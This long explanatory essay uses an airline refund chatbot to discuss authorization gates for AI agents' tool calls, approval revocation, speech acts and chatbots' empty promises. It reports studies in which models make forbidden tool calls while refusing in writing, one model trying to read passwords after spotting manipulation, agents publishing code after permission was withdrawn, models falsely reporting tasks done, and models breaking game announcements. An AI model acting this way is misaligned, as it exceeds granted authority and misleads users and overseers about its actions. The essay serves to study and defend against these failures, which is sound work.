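Suppose a passenger tells an airline's chatbot that her bag arrived a day late and asks for her $80 baggage fee back. The airline's refund tool allows refunds of up to $100 without review.

1. The model proposes a refund by filling in fixed fields: the booking number, the amount, the currency and a reason code. Engineers call this a typed request, because each field accepts only one kind of value.
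2. The gate checks who is asking. It confirms that the request comes from the airline's customer-service system, that this system currently has permission to issue refunds, and that the passenger has logged in.
3. The gate checks what the request is for and compares it with the limits. The amount is under $100, and "delayed bag" is on the list of accepted reasons.
4. If the request needs a person's approval, the gate holds it until that person decides. An $80 refund doesn't need approval.
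5. The payment software sends the money, and the gate logs the request, the decision and the time.

If the passenger instead wants $400 for a canceled flight, the gate holds the request at the fourth step and sends it to a supervisor. The payment software acts only if the supervisor approves. If she refuses, the model receives her reason and can pass it on to the passenger.

*Mandato* (2026) defines the decision precisely, using a mandate that the principal signs in advance. The gate permits a call if some grant in the mandate covers it and lets the agent act alone. It escalates the call if the only grants that cover it require confirmation, and it denies everything else. The airline might issue one grant for refunds up to $100 without review and another for refunds up to $1,000 with a supervisor's approval. The $80 request then goes through, the $400 request goes to the supervisor, and the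 gate refuses a request for $1,500. The gate also refuses a call if it can't verify the signature, if the mandate has expired or if the tool is unknown.

No model takes part in this decision. A passenger with a moving story may persuade the chatbot to request $400, but the gate only compares numbers.

In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) describes a similar gate developed by his company, APort. Each agent carries a signed "passport" that lists what it may do and within what limits. The sample passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. If the checking service is down, the gate blocks the call by default, but the operator can change this during development. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, too short for a passenger waiting for a refund to notice. When Uchibeke published the design in March 2026, the specification included a step that sends a call to a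 person, but the company's own software did not yet implement it.

### What the gate guarantees

The airline's gate stops the refund tool from paying anything without authority, or more than $100 without a supervisor's approval. It does so even if the model misinterprets the passenger or fails to follow its instructions.

The refund limit is only a regulative rule for a human clerk, who can open the till and hand over $400 whatever her manager has said. The gate makes the limit work more like a constitutive rule, because a request counts as a refund only if it passes the gate, and an unauthorized request misfires.

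The guarantee depends on the limits being correct. If somebody types $1,000 instead of $100, the gate will allow $1,000 refunds. The inputs also have to be accurate. If the model fills in the reason code, the gate can confirm that the model wrote "delayed bag" but not that a bag was late, so it would be better to check the airline's baggage records. Finally, there must be no other route to the same effect. If the chatbot can also issue travel vouchers, the voucher tool needs its own gate.

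Uchibeke adds that the surrounding software must call the gate, the gate must work as designed, and the keys that sign the passports must not have been stolen. He also excludes actions that are within an agent's authority but have unintended effects. An $80 refund for the wrong passenger's bag would be one. The gate establishes that the airline allowed a payment of that kind, but not that the payment was right.

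The gate has no control over the conversation either, so the model can still write that the $400 is on its way.

### Messages that carried labels

Software engineers had the idea of typed acts long before language models. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) traces it to KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which grew out of a US defense research program in the late 1980s. KQML applied speech act theory to messages between programs. Each message included a label for the act it performed, such as "tell," and its content, such as "raining."

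The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, developed a more formal language called FIPA-ACL. Its library defines 22 acts, including "inform," "request," "agree" and "propose" (FIPA, 2002). In one example, a program requests that another deliver a box, and the second program agrees but gives the job low priority. The receiving program doesn't have to work out whether a sentence was an order or a remark, because each message is labeled with its act.

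FIPA defined the labels by what the sender believes and intends. If *i* is the sender, *j* the receiver and φ the content, *i* may inform *j* of φ only when

B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ).

B stands for belief. The formula requires that the sender believe φ, and that it not believe the receiver already has a view on φ, whether settled ("Bif") or uncertain ("Uif"). The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ, written B*ⱼ*φ. "Agree" is defined as informing the other program that one intends to do what it asked, so as defined it is closer to a report about the sender's plans than to a promise.

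The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in the 1990s that nobody could check whether a program was following such definitions, which makes them of little use as a standard. An outsider can see a message labeled "inform" with the content "raining," but can't see whether the sender believes it, and for many programs it isn't clear what believing it would mean. FIPA had assumed that senders were sincere and put the exceptions outside its scope. That assumption is risky when the programs belong to a buyer and a seller.

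Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. He compared this to an auction, where a bidder owes the price even if she never meant to pay. Austin made the same point about people who promise in bad faith. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, restate the view with a sale. A seller's offer creates a commitment. When the buyer accepts, she becomes committed to paying the price and the seller to supplying the goods. Anyone with a record of the messages can work out who owes what. Chopra et al. also point out that a "quote" can be either a report of the last trading price or an offer to sell, so a standard has to specify which.

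Researchers have largely come to accept Singh's view. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), many modern approaches define messages by commitments and other publicly observable facts rather than by beliefs and intentions. The older languages declined, which Liu attributes to their uncheckable definitions, heavy infrastructure and poor fit with the web.

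Singh's approach suits a refund request well. The airline's rules define what the request means, the log shows who made and approved it, and the gate doesn't depend on what the model believed. It works just as well if Tiehen is right that language models can't perform speech acts. The labels are less helpful for a tool that sends email, since "send message" identifies the tool but not whether the message is an apology or a job offer.

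Language models mostly write prose without any labels. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of agents playing *Among Us*, shows how a system can still separate talk from effects. The agents could write anything during meetings, but the game removed a player only after counting votes, which the agents cast separately. In 1,100 games, no agent made a declaration, in Searle's sense of making something so by saying it. Who won depended a good deal on how many players the agents voted out, and hardly at all on how much they talked.

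### When the text refuses and the call goes ahead

A gate would be less necessary if a model that refused a request in words could be relied on not to carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira, two independent researchers, tested this in *Mind the GAP* (February 2026). They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field they used seven requests that the model should have refused, some with a known manipulation technique, and two legitimate ones. They ran every request under three sets of instructions: one neutral, one telling the model to verify that an action was authorized before calling a tool, and one encouraging it to use tools freely.

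Fixed rules, not another model's judgment, determined whether a run was safe. A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call, so an attempt counted against the model even if a gate blocked it. The table gives the share of safe runs for the requests that the models should have refused.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to verify authorization | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
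| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The comparison between models is less informative than it looks, because a model that never calls a tool counts as safe, and Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs under neutral instructions. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11–24% of the time. These rates are low partly because the scoring treated any call to a data-retrieval tool as forbidden in four of the six fields. DeepSeek's safety score improved when it was encouraged to use tools, mostly because it used them less.

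The paper's main finding is that a model can make a forbidden call and still refuse the request in its final message. In one example, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document. When the instructions told the models to verify authorization, this still happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, at least once with every model. Nearly half of those cases were in law, where talk of privilege and confidentiality reliably prompted a written refusal. GPT-5.2 had the worst result. When encouraged to use tools, it refused in writing in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

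Some of these cases may be less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, so a model might have looked up a patient's records and then refused to share them. The lookup is still a breach, though a smaller one than handing the records over. With a refund tool, refusing after the call would not help, because the money would already be gone.

They also ran the tests with and without a gate. Under neutral instructions, the gate reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to private data in the model's reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed a reduction of less than about ten points. In one run, Claude recognized that a user was trying to manipulate it, but reasoned that the tools had their own access controls and tried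 to read four passwords and keys. The gate blocked these attempts, which would have gone through without it.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, so its rates are a poor guide to current systems. *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) found the same gap in other models. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, but once it had tools, it acted unsafely on 52% of the requests it had refused. Command-R-7B refused about as often in chat, but its rate of unsafe action was roughly a fifth of Qwen3-14B's. These are small models, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is in the best ones, but it gives companies good reason to test the tool calls themselves, whatever the model writes alongside them.

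### Approval that lapses before the payment

A gate can check a request correctly and still let through a payment that nobody authorizes any longer. Suppose the supervisor approves the $400 refund at 2:00. At 2:05 she learns that the passenger took a later flight and withdraws her approval. At 2:10 the payment software reaches the refund in its queue and sends the money. The request has not changed since she approved it, so a check of the request alone would not detect the withdrawal.

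Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three AI agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the software did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten. He also found that two widely used agent toolkits, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside facts.

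*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate that saves the exact call, suspends it while a supervisor decides whether to approve it, and resumes it unchanged. This ensures that the software does what she approved, but the request may be out of date by the time it runs.

Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority in the same operation that makes the payment, so that nothing can change between the check and the payment. At that moment the software must have one complete justification: the approval is still in force, the facts it relied on still hold, any earlier steps are finished, the request exactly matches what the supervisor approved, and nobody has canceled the process making it.

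These conditions have to hold together, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose one supervisor approves the refund while the booking shows a canceled flight. The airline then rebooks the passenger. A second supervisor approves the refund for the changed booking, but later withdraws. If the gate asks whether any approval is still in force, the answer is yes, because of the first supervisor. If it asks whether any approval matches the current booking, the answer is again yes, because of the second. Yet no approval in force covers the booking as it now stands. With *J* for a justification and *r* for a requirement, the faulty gate checks

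∀*r* ∃*J* (*J* meets *r*),

meaning that each requirement has some justification that meets it. It should check

∃*J* ∀*r* (*J* meets *r*),

meaning that a single justification meets every requirement. Santos-Grueiro proved properties of this design in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs assume that the people and systems that supply approvals are honest. His guarantee also excludes facts that the airline's policy leaves out and payments that bypass the check.

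He tested five models on tasks whose instructions stated the authorization rule. When they were notified in time that an approval had changed, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. The better models apparently respected a withdrawal they knew about but seldom checked for one. A human employee might not check either, which is a reason to build the check into the payment software rather than expect the model to be more diligent.

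In a set of software tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish code to a live system after the owner had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only whether the code had changed accepted all 12 attempts, and a service that also checked authority accepted none. When refused without advance notice, the agents published instead to a test system for which they had separate permission in 11 of 12 cases. The instructions had named that alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents would find a permitted option by themselves. The extra checking added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

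Withdrawing the approval may be too late once the payment request has gone to the bank. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that a system should not presume such a request canceled, but must find out what happened to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because a withdrawal can stop a second attempt while leaving the outcome of the first unknown. The airline would have to ask the bank before telling the passenger anything. Similarly, FIPA's "cancel" message told the other program that the sender no longer wanted something done, but did not oblige that program to stop.

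### Approvals that nobody reads

If the supervisor approves 300 refunds an hour, her click authorizes each payment but protects nobody, like a lawyer's signature on a court filing the lawyer hasn't read.

Asking her more often can make this worse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. It offers no measurements, but the claim will seem plausible to anyone who has clicked through many cookie notices. Asking too rarely is also risky, since a permission that made sense at the first step of a long task may not at the fiftieth. An airline that lowered its limit from $100 to $20 might not be safer, because its supervisors would see many more small refunds and might spend less time on the $400 ones.

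One remedy is to ask a person to approve decisions rather than individual calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that several tool calls may carry out one decision that a person has already approved. It suggests letting an agent first explore with limited permission, then plan within the permissions it has, and make a separate request if it needs more. If a family of four misses a connection, the supervisor could approve one plan that changes four tickets and refunds up to $400, instead of answering five prompts, and she would have more reason to read it. The gate would then need to identify which calls belong to the plan, which is harder than comparing an amount with a limit.

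*Mandato* also lets a principal ratify, after the fact, an action that the gate denied or escalated, much as a shop can adopt a promise its clerk had no authority to make. The log keeps the original refusal and adds the later approval below it, so nobody can pretend that permission existed from the start.

### An internet draft on "candidate acts"

The broadest proposal, in *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)* by Das (2026), would apply this treatment to any AI output that could have an outside effect. It starts from the rule that an AI output "is not authority to act." Software would turn each output into a "candidate act" with no effect. A protected system would then check where the output came from, whether the evidence supports its factual claims, what it would cause and whether the applicable policies are current. If the candidate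 act passed, the system would issue a permit for that one act, which the receiving software would verify before acting. In the stricter version, the receiving software cannot complete the act without data that the permit supplies.

Das posted the proposal on September 8, 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, which has no standing as a standard. Anyone can submit such a working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft carries a notice that it is inappropriate to cite Internet-Drafts except as "work in progress." It expires on March 13, 2027, and its intended status is only informational. Das also lists his related patent applications in the draft.

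Checking factual claims goes well beyond what the airline's gate does, and it would have caught a refund for a bag that was never late. It is also the hardest part to build. When there is no reliable source to check a claim against, Das would have the system refuse the act, quarantine it or ask a person, so in many fields people would still do much of the checking. He acknowledges that the draft does not measure how much delay the checks would add, or settle who should run the protected system and who would be liable for its mistakes. He also acknowledges that it has no formal way to catch a plan whose steps are each acceptable but whose combined effect is not.

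Das lists messages and recommendations among the outputs that can be candidate acts, but he exempts text that a system merely displays to the user who asked for it, if the text has no external effect. This exemption works for a poem, but it is harder to apply to a sentence on a passenger's screen that promises her $400. Displaying the sentence moves no money, yet the airline may have to honor the promise.

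## Why acts still happen in free text

Suppose the supervisor refuses the $400 refund, or the model never requests it. Either way, the gate has worked and no money moves. The chatbot then writes to the passenger, "You will get your $400 back within five days." She reads this on the airline's own website, assumes the matter is settled, and misses the deadline for disputing the charge with her bank. The payment system has no record of a refund, but a court could treat the message as the airline's promise or, as in *Moffatt*, as a careless misstatement that the airline must pay for.

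The airline might try to check the chatbot's sentences the way it checks tool calls, but this is harder because its engineers decide only what a tool call, such as a refund request, does, and not the effect of a sentence.

### One sentence, different acts

The force of a sentence depends on its words, the speaker's standing, the setting and the hearer's uptake. A check that uses only the words must give identical sentences the same result, so if a sentence is a promise on one occasion and not on another, the check will get one of the two wrong, however it is designed.

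The same sentence can be a promise in one context and not in another. "You will get your $400 back within five days" is a promise when an airline's chatbot writes it to a passenger. It is not a promise when the chatbot writes it in a practice dialogue that a manager requested for training new staff, or as a translation of a French email that a passenger pasted in.

If a cautious airline blocked every sentence that would be a promise in some setting, it would block many harmless sentences, including a plain "yes." The filter would have to catch "yes" because the passenger can supply the content of the promise herself. If she writes, "So I'll have the $400 by Friday?" and the chatbot answers "Yes," the airline is in the same position as if the chatbot had written out the promise.

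Tang and colleagues found both kinds of error when they searched for promises of later action in 49,368 replies from real conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. When people checked 49 of the empty promises that the detection program had flagged, they confirmed only seven. Most of the others were part of a story, an email or a role-play that the user had requested, or described what the model was about to do in the same reply. The program made these errors even though it had the user's message and instructions to ignore text drafted for the user, so having part of the context doesn't help if a check uses it badly. A search for the usual wording, such as "I'll" or "remind you," would also have missed about 14% of the replies that the program counted as containing an empty promise.

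A check with access to the rest of the setting can do much better. The airline knows whether the chat is on its customer site, whether the passenger has logged in and whether anyone has approved a refund for her booking. The check can therefore look for an approved $400 refund instead of judging whether a sentence sounds like a promise. If there is no approved refund, it can hold the message.

Some of what determines a sentence's force is still missing when the check runs. The passenger's uptake comes after the airline sends the message, and a court decides later whether a reasonable customer would have relied on it. The courts in Hamm and Hangzhou disagreed even about whose words a chatbot's output was. So the check can only predict what act the sentence will turn out to be. The prediction should usually be good for refunds, since the airline can look up the relevant fact, but there may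 be no record to look up for a sentence about a rash.

### Three routes to a consequence

Text can have consequences without a tool call in three ways. In the first, saying something is itself the act, whoever says it. For example, the airline owes the passenger her money as soon as she has read and understood the refund message, at least if a court finds a contract. A hospital system's output would work similarly if the hospital had a rule that it counts as a diagnosis.

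Other text has consequences only because a person carries it out. For example, if Scott Winters's account is accurate, he developed blood clots because he rested in a recliner on ChatGPT's advice. According to his complaint, as summarized in ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the chatbot also used his religious beliefs to strengthen his trust in its assessments. The advice didn't oblige him to do anything. The harm came from his following it, so the harm is an effect in Austin's sense. ChatGPT may also have performed an act of advising, but the harm doesn't depend on that. A man who copied a treatment from a hospital drama could also end up in intensive care, even though the actor hadn't advised anyone.

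Text can also have consequences because another program treats it as an instruction. Suppose the airline's accounting department runs a program that reads the day's chats each night and pays any refund it finds in them. The chatbot's sentence then moves $400 without passing the gate. Tang and colleagues found in the chat logs that some users had connected the model to software that ran commands it wrote as ordinary text, such as "write to file." They removed 630 of these replies from their sample because those models in effect had tools.

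Such text is an order, and effectively a tool call, if the designers meant the second program to obey the first. But if the second program picks up a sentence that the chatbot wrote for a passenger, the payment is an accident, like a smart speaker placing an order because a character on television said its name.

The difference matters for prevention. The airline can put a gate in front of the accounting program so that a sentence in a chat log no longer triggers a payment. That gate doesn't prevent the commitment, which arises when the passenger reads the message. Nor can a gate be placed between a reader and his recliner, because no software connects them.

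A single message can take all three routes. "We have approved your $400 refund, so show this at the service desk" may commit the airline, lead a clerk to hand over cash, and trigger the accounting program overnight.

### Promises that nothing can keep

In their main experiment on empty promises, Tang and colleagues gave models requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had only tools that cannot do anything after the conversation, such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added one that can: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass a case to human staff.

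Without tools, the small models failed 45.9% of the time. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of cases and falsely reported that the task was already done ("Done! I've set a reminder") in 8.7%. Giving them a scheduler cut the failure rate to 14.8%. Even then, in 7.6% of the cases where a promise required a call to the scheduler, the model promised without making the call. That figure excludes replies that mainly asked the user for details.

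The role in the instructions changed what the models promised. As a support agent for a utility company, they failed less often, in 30.6% of replies without tools. But 27.3% of their promises committed a colleague or team to do something, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. This matters more to an airline than the overall rate, because a company's support agent is the speaker whose words are most likely to bind it. When the support agent could open a ticket, these empty promises disappeared. Adding a tool can therefore make a company's free text safer by making its promises true.

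They also tested what happens when the model, or a check on it, has more of the setting.

- A paragraph stating what the model could do after its reply reduced failures without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%. It made no difference when the model had a scheduler.
- A checker that knew the model's tools, and had the model rewrite any reply it flagged, reduced failures by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 with a scheduler.

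The second result probably overstates how well the method works, because the same checker scored the rewritten replies. The checker also judged replies more harshly than people did. If every reply on which they disagreed counts as acceptable, the failure rate without tools falls to about 31.5%, which is still a high rate of worthless promises. GPT-6.1 Sol seldom made such promises. In 81.6% of its replies without tools, it said plainly that it couldn't do what the user wanted or explained how the user could do it. The risk is greatest for companies that run small, cheap models.

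### Who may cancel a promise

People also use words to release others from promises, and this requires standing, just as making a promise does. If the passenger writes "Forget the refund," the airline no longer owes it to her. But the airline still owes her the refund if her brother types the same words into the chat, unless she has let him decide.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether models detect the difference. In their simulated office chat, a team member, Alice, asks a shared AI assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves, so it was the same whoever later tried to cancel. The attempt to cancel came from Alice, a colleague she had put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Some attempts were explicit, some were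 only hints, and some were reports that Alice had changed her mind. In other runs, Alice canceled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. The full design had 1,440 conversations, and the results come from 1,080 of them.

Under the researchers' rule, only Alice, someone she names, or someone authorized by company policy can release the assistant from its promise. A manager can't do so by rank alone. The table shows how often each model got this wrong, first without the rule in its instructions and then with a paragraph stating it.

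| Model | Did the task after a valid cancellation | Dropped the task, without asking Alice, after an invalid one | Obeyed a colleague who revived a canceled task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, then 62% | 18%, then 13% | 94%, then 89% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, then 43% | 19%, then 5% | 100%, then 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, then 25% | 61%, then 56% | 67%, then 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, then 8% | 64%, then 21% | 72%, then 11% |
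| GPT-6 Luna | 21%, then 49% | 58%, then 24% | 72%, then 44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0%, then 0% | 28%, then 1% | 8%, then 0% |

Models dropped some tasks only because they lost track of them. Llama dropped 64% of tasks that nobody had canceled, so its 61% is weak evidence of whose instructions it follows.

Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation but booked the room anyway a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the conversation but accepted instructions from almost anyone. With no stated rule, a colleague's outright "don't book it" made them drop the task in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. They responded to the words without considering whether the colleague had the standing to cancel, a mistake that a filter reading only words can't avoid.

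The researchers also had five of the models keep a written list of their promises and any changes to them. Without the rule, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42–85% of runs. With both the list and the rule, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of conversations correctly, up from 49% with the rule alone. It needed the list to keep track of what had happened and the rule to determine whose words counted.

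The experiment took place in a scripted office. A human assistant might also believe a colleague who said the meeting room was no longer needed, and the colleague would usually be right. But the same habit is dangerous in an agent that handles refunds or medicines. The experiment is also relevant to programs that act on other programs' text. When a bot posted the cancellation, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with Alice in 97% of runs even without a stated rule, so it did not treat everything in the channel as an instruction.

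### Announcements that models did not keep

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines commitments that a model could keep but might gain by breaking. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six standard games with three to five players. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, someone who promises five tokens and contributes none gains 2.5 tokens by breaking the promise, and each of the others loses 2.5.

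Each model received a prompt with its own public announcement and those of the other players, and had to give its actual move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

"Promise" is a strong word for these announcements, because the researchers assigned them and the prompt told each model to maximize its payout. A person handed a card that read "You announced five tokens" and told to win as much as possible might not feel bound by the card either. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own. That may be so, but a model could also treat its own announcements differently, and we can't tell from this experiment.

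Many of the departures also did no harm. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without making the group worse off, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. Shi and colleagues add that most departures happened without "verbalized awareness," meaning the model's written reasoning didn't acknowledge breaking a promise. That is weak evidence about what the models had registered, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning.

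This evidence bears on whether other players should rely on the announcements. It doesn't show that the announcements lacked force, because on Austin's view a broken promise is still a promise. A game designer could make the announcements reliable by having the software carry out whatever a player announced. The announcement would then be the move, and no model could depart from it. Similarly, the airline could let its chatbot announce a refund only after the payment software had accepted it.

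### What readers do with medical advice

Advice offers no such fix, because the reader decides what to do next. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run at Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or health website.

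| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots at naming a condition and about as well at choosing what to do.

Part of the trouble was that people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People also discarded good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, roughly twice the share of people's final answers that included one. In one extreme case, the fault lay with the model. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

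The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old, although Winters says he consulted one of them, GPT-4o. Participants were imagining an illness, which may have made them less careful than real patients. Newer models may be better at drawing out symptoms, but the trial gives a reason to test that with people, because results from a language model playing the patient did not reliably predict what real participants did. ArentFox Schiff cites a Mount Sinai evaluation of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

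Missing information can't be the whole explanation. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed people in Germany a finished answer based on the full description of a case. ChatGPT's answers barely changed the accuracy of their decisions (54.8% before, 54.2% after), while answers from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%.

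Other evidence suggests that people act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed these topics said they had followed its advice, and the rate stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. These figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some participants may have been generous in what they counted as following advice. Still, the trials together suggest that many readers act on a chatbot's advice but aren't good at picking out the part that is right.

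Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 736 decisions about skin conditions, without warning them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

### The reader's own choice

One could object that a reader who follows advice acts on his own choice, and that ChatGPT didn't put Winters in a recliner. On this view, a chatbot's text is like a library book, and calling it a consequential act treats adults as if they automatically do whatever they read.

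The evidence supports part of this. Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people and found that they used the tools to gather and analyze information but made the final decision themselves. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. The Oxford participants ignored many correct suggestions, so they weren't simply doing whatever was suggested.

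But a patient also makes the final decision when a doctor advises him, and her advice is still an act, separate from his taking the tablets. Licensing laws and malpractice suits concern her act, so they can apply even though he is free to ignore her.

The objection is stronger as an argument about who should bear the harm. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their work on legal causation, held that a later person's act normally breaks the chain of responsibility when it is free, deliberate and informed. The last condition is the one that matters here. A man who knows that his symptoms could mean a blood clot and stays at home anyway has made an informed choice. If a chatbot has told him the symptoms are nothing to worry about, he has chosen freely, but on the basis of a falsehood from his adviser. This suggests that a company's responsibility should shrink as the reader's ability to judge the advice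 grows, since a physician who accepts a wrong answer about a rash has less excuse than a patient.

The objection doesn't apply to the other two routes. The airline owes the passenger her refund because of what it told her, whatever she chooses to do next. An accounting program that pays whatever appears in the chat log makes no choice that could relieve anyone of responsibility.

### Authority that nobody challenged

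A reader's trust in a chatbot also raises the possibility that a speaker can acquire standing during a conversation. Suppose some friends are planning a trip and nobody is in charge. One of them starts handing out jobs, the others do them, and by the end of the evening she is running the trip. She had no authority when she gave her first instruction, but she gained it because nobody objected.

The philosopher Ishani Maitra used this kind of case to explain how someone without an official position can speak with authority. She was writing about racist abuse by ordinary people, such as a train passenger whom no one in the carriage challenges. Langton (2015) describes the mechanism as accommodation. If someone mentions "my sister's dog," listeners usually just accept that she has a sister. Similarly, when someone gives an instruction as if entitled to, listeners who don't object accept the entitlement,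 which gives the instruction force. Langton distinguishes practical authority, which lets a speaker tell people what to do, from epistemic authority, which an expert has. She adds that hearers "may need, sometimes, to stop helping."

The account fits a chatbot in a group very well. If the office assistant writes "Bob, you do the slides" and the team goes along with this for a month, the assistant has the same kind of practical authority as the friend who ran the trip, and the team can take it back by objecting. The account also raises a problem for Wei and colleagues' rule, because a colleague's cancellation might come to have force if Alice reads it and lets it stand. In the experiment, though, whenever the assistant asked Alice in a run where the promise still held, she said she still wanted the room, so her silence in the channel didn't show that she accepted the cancellation.

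It fits less well when one person consults a chatbot alone. There are no bystanders to object, and the user often grants the authority before the chatbot has written anything. Someone who asks "Can I stop taking these tablets?" is already treating the answer as permission. Their trust probably comes more from the product's reputation, or the medical sources it cites, than from anyone's silence. Some of Maitra's critics similarly argue that a human speaker's authority depends on the wider social background and can't arise within a single conversation.

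Being treated as an expert also doesn't make a speaker right. If everyone on a trip follows one person, she is its leader, because leading consists largely in being followed. A chatbot that a million people treat as a doctor may give their decisions the weight of medical orders, but treating it as a doctor doesn't change how the tablets affect them.

Users also can't give a chatbot official standing by staying silent. An insurer doesn't have to accept a chatbot's diagnosis just because the patient didn't object, and a state can still require a license even if users are content. Silence counts only when it comes from whoever controls the standing in question, which for the refund is the airline. If its chatbot promises refunds for six months and the airline knows this and pays every one, the next passenger has good reason to believe that the chatbot is allowed to promise them, and a court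 could find apparent authority even if the airline had never approved the practice.

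## Filters, disclaimers and fixed answer formats

An airline can't intercept a chatbot's message once it has been sent to a passenger, but it can control what it sends. It can attach a disclaimer, run each message through a filter, limit the chatbot to a short list of answers, or get the passenger to agree that nothing in the chat is binding. How much each measure helps depends on whether the authority the chatbot lacks was needed for the act to exist, to be permitted, or to bind someone else.

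### Disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions based on common internet searches and on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images. They searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice." For the written questions, the share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the average also fell from 12.4% for the 2023 models to 7.5% for the 2024 models.

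The reported share of image answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number doesn't fit the paper's own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer in 68.8% of its answers about X-rays and about a quarter of its other image answers, so a plain average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

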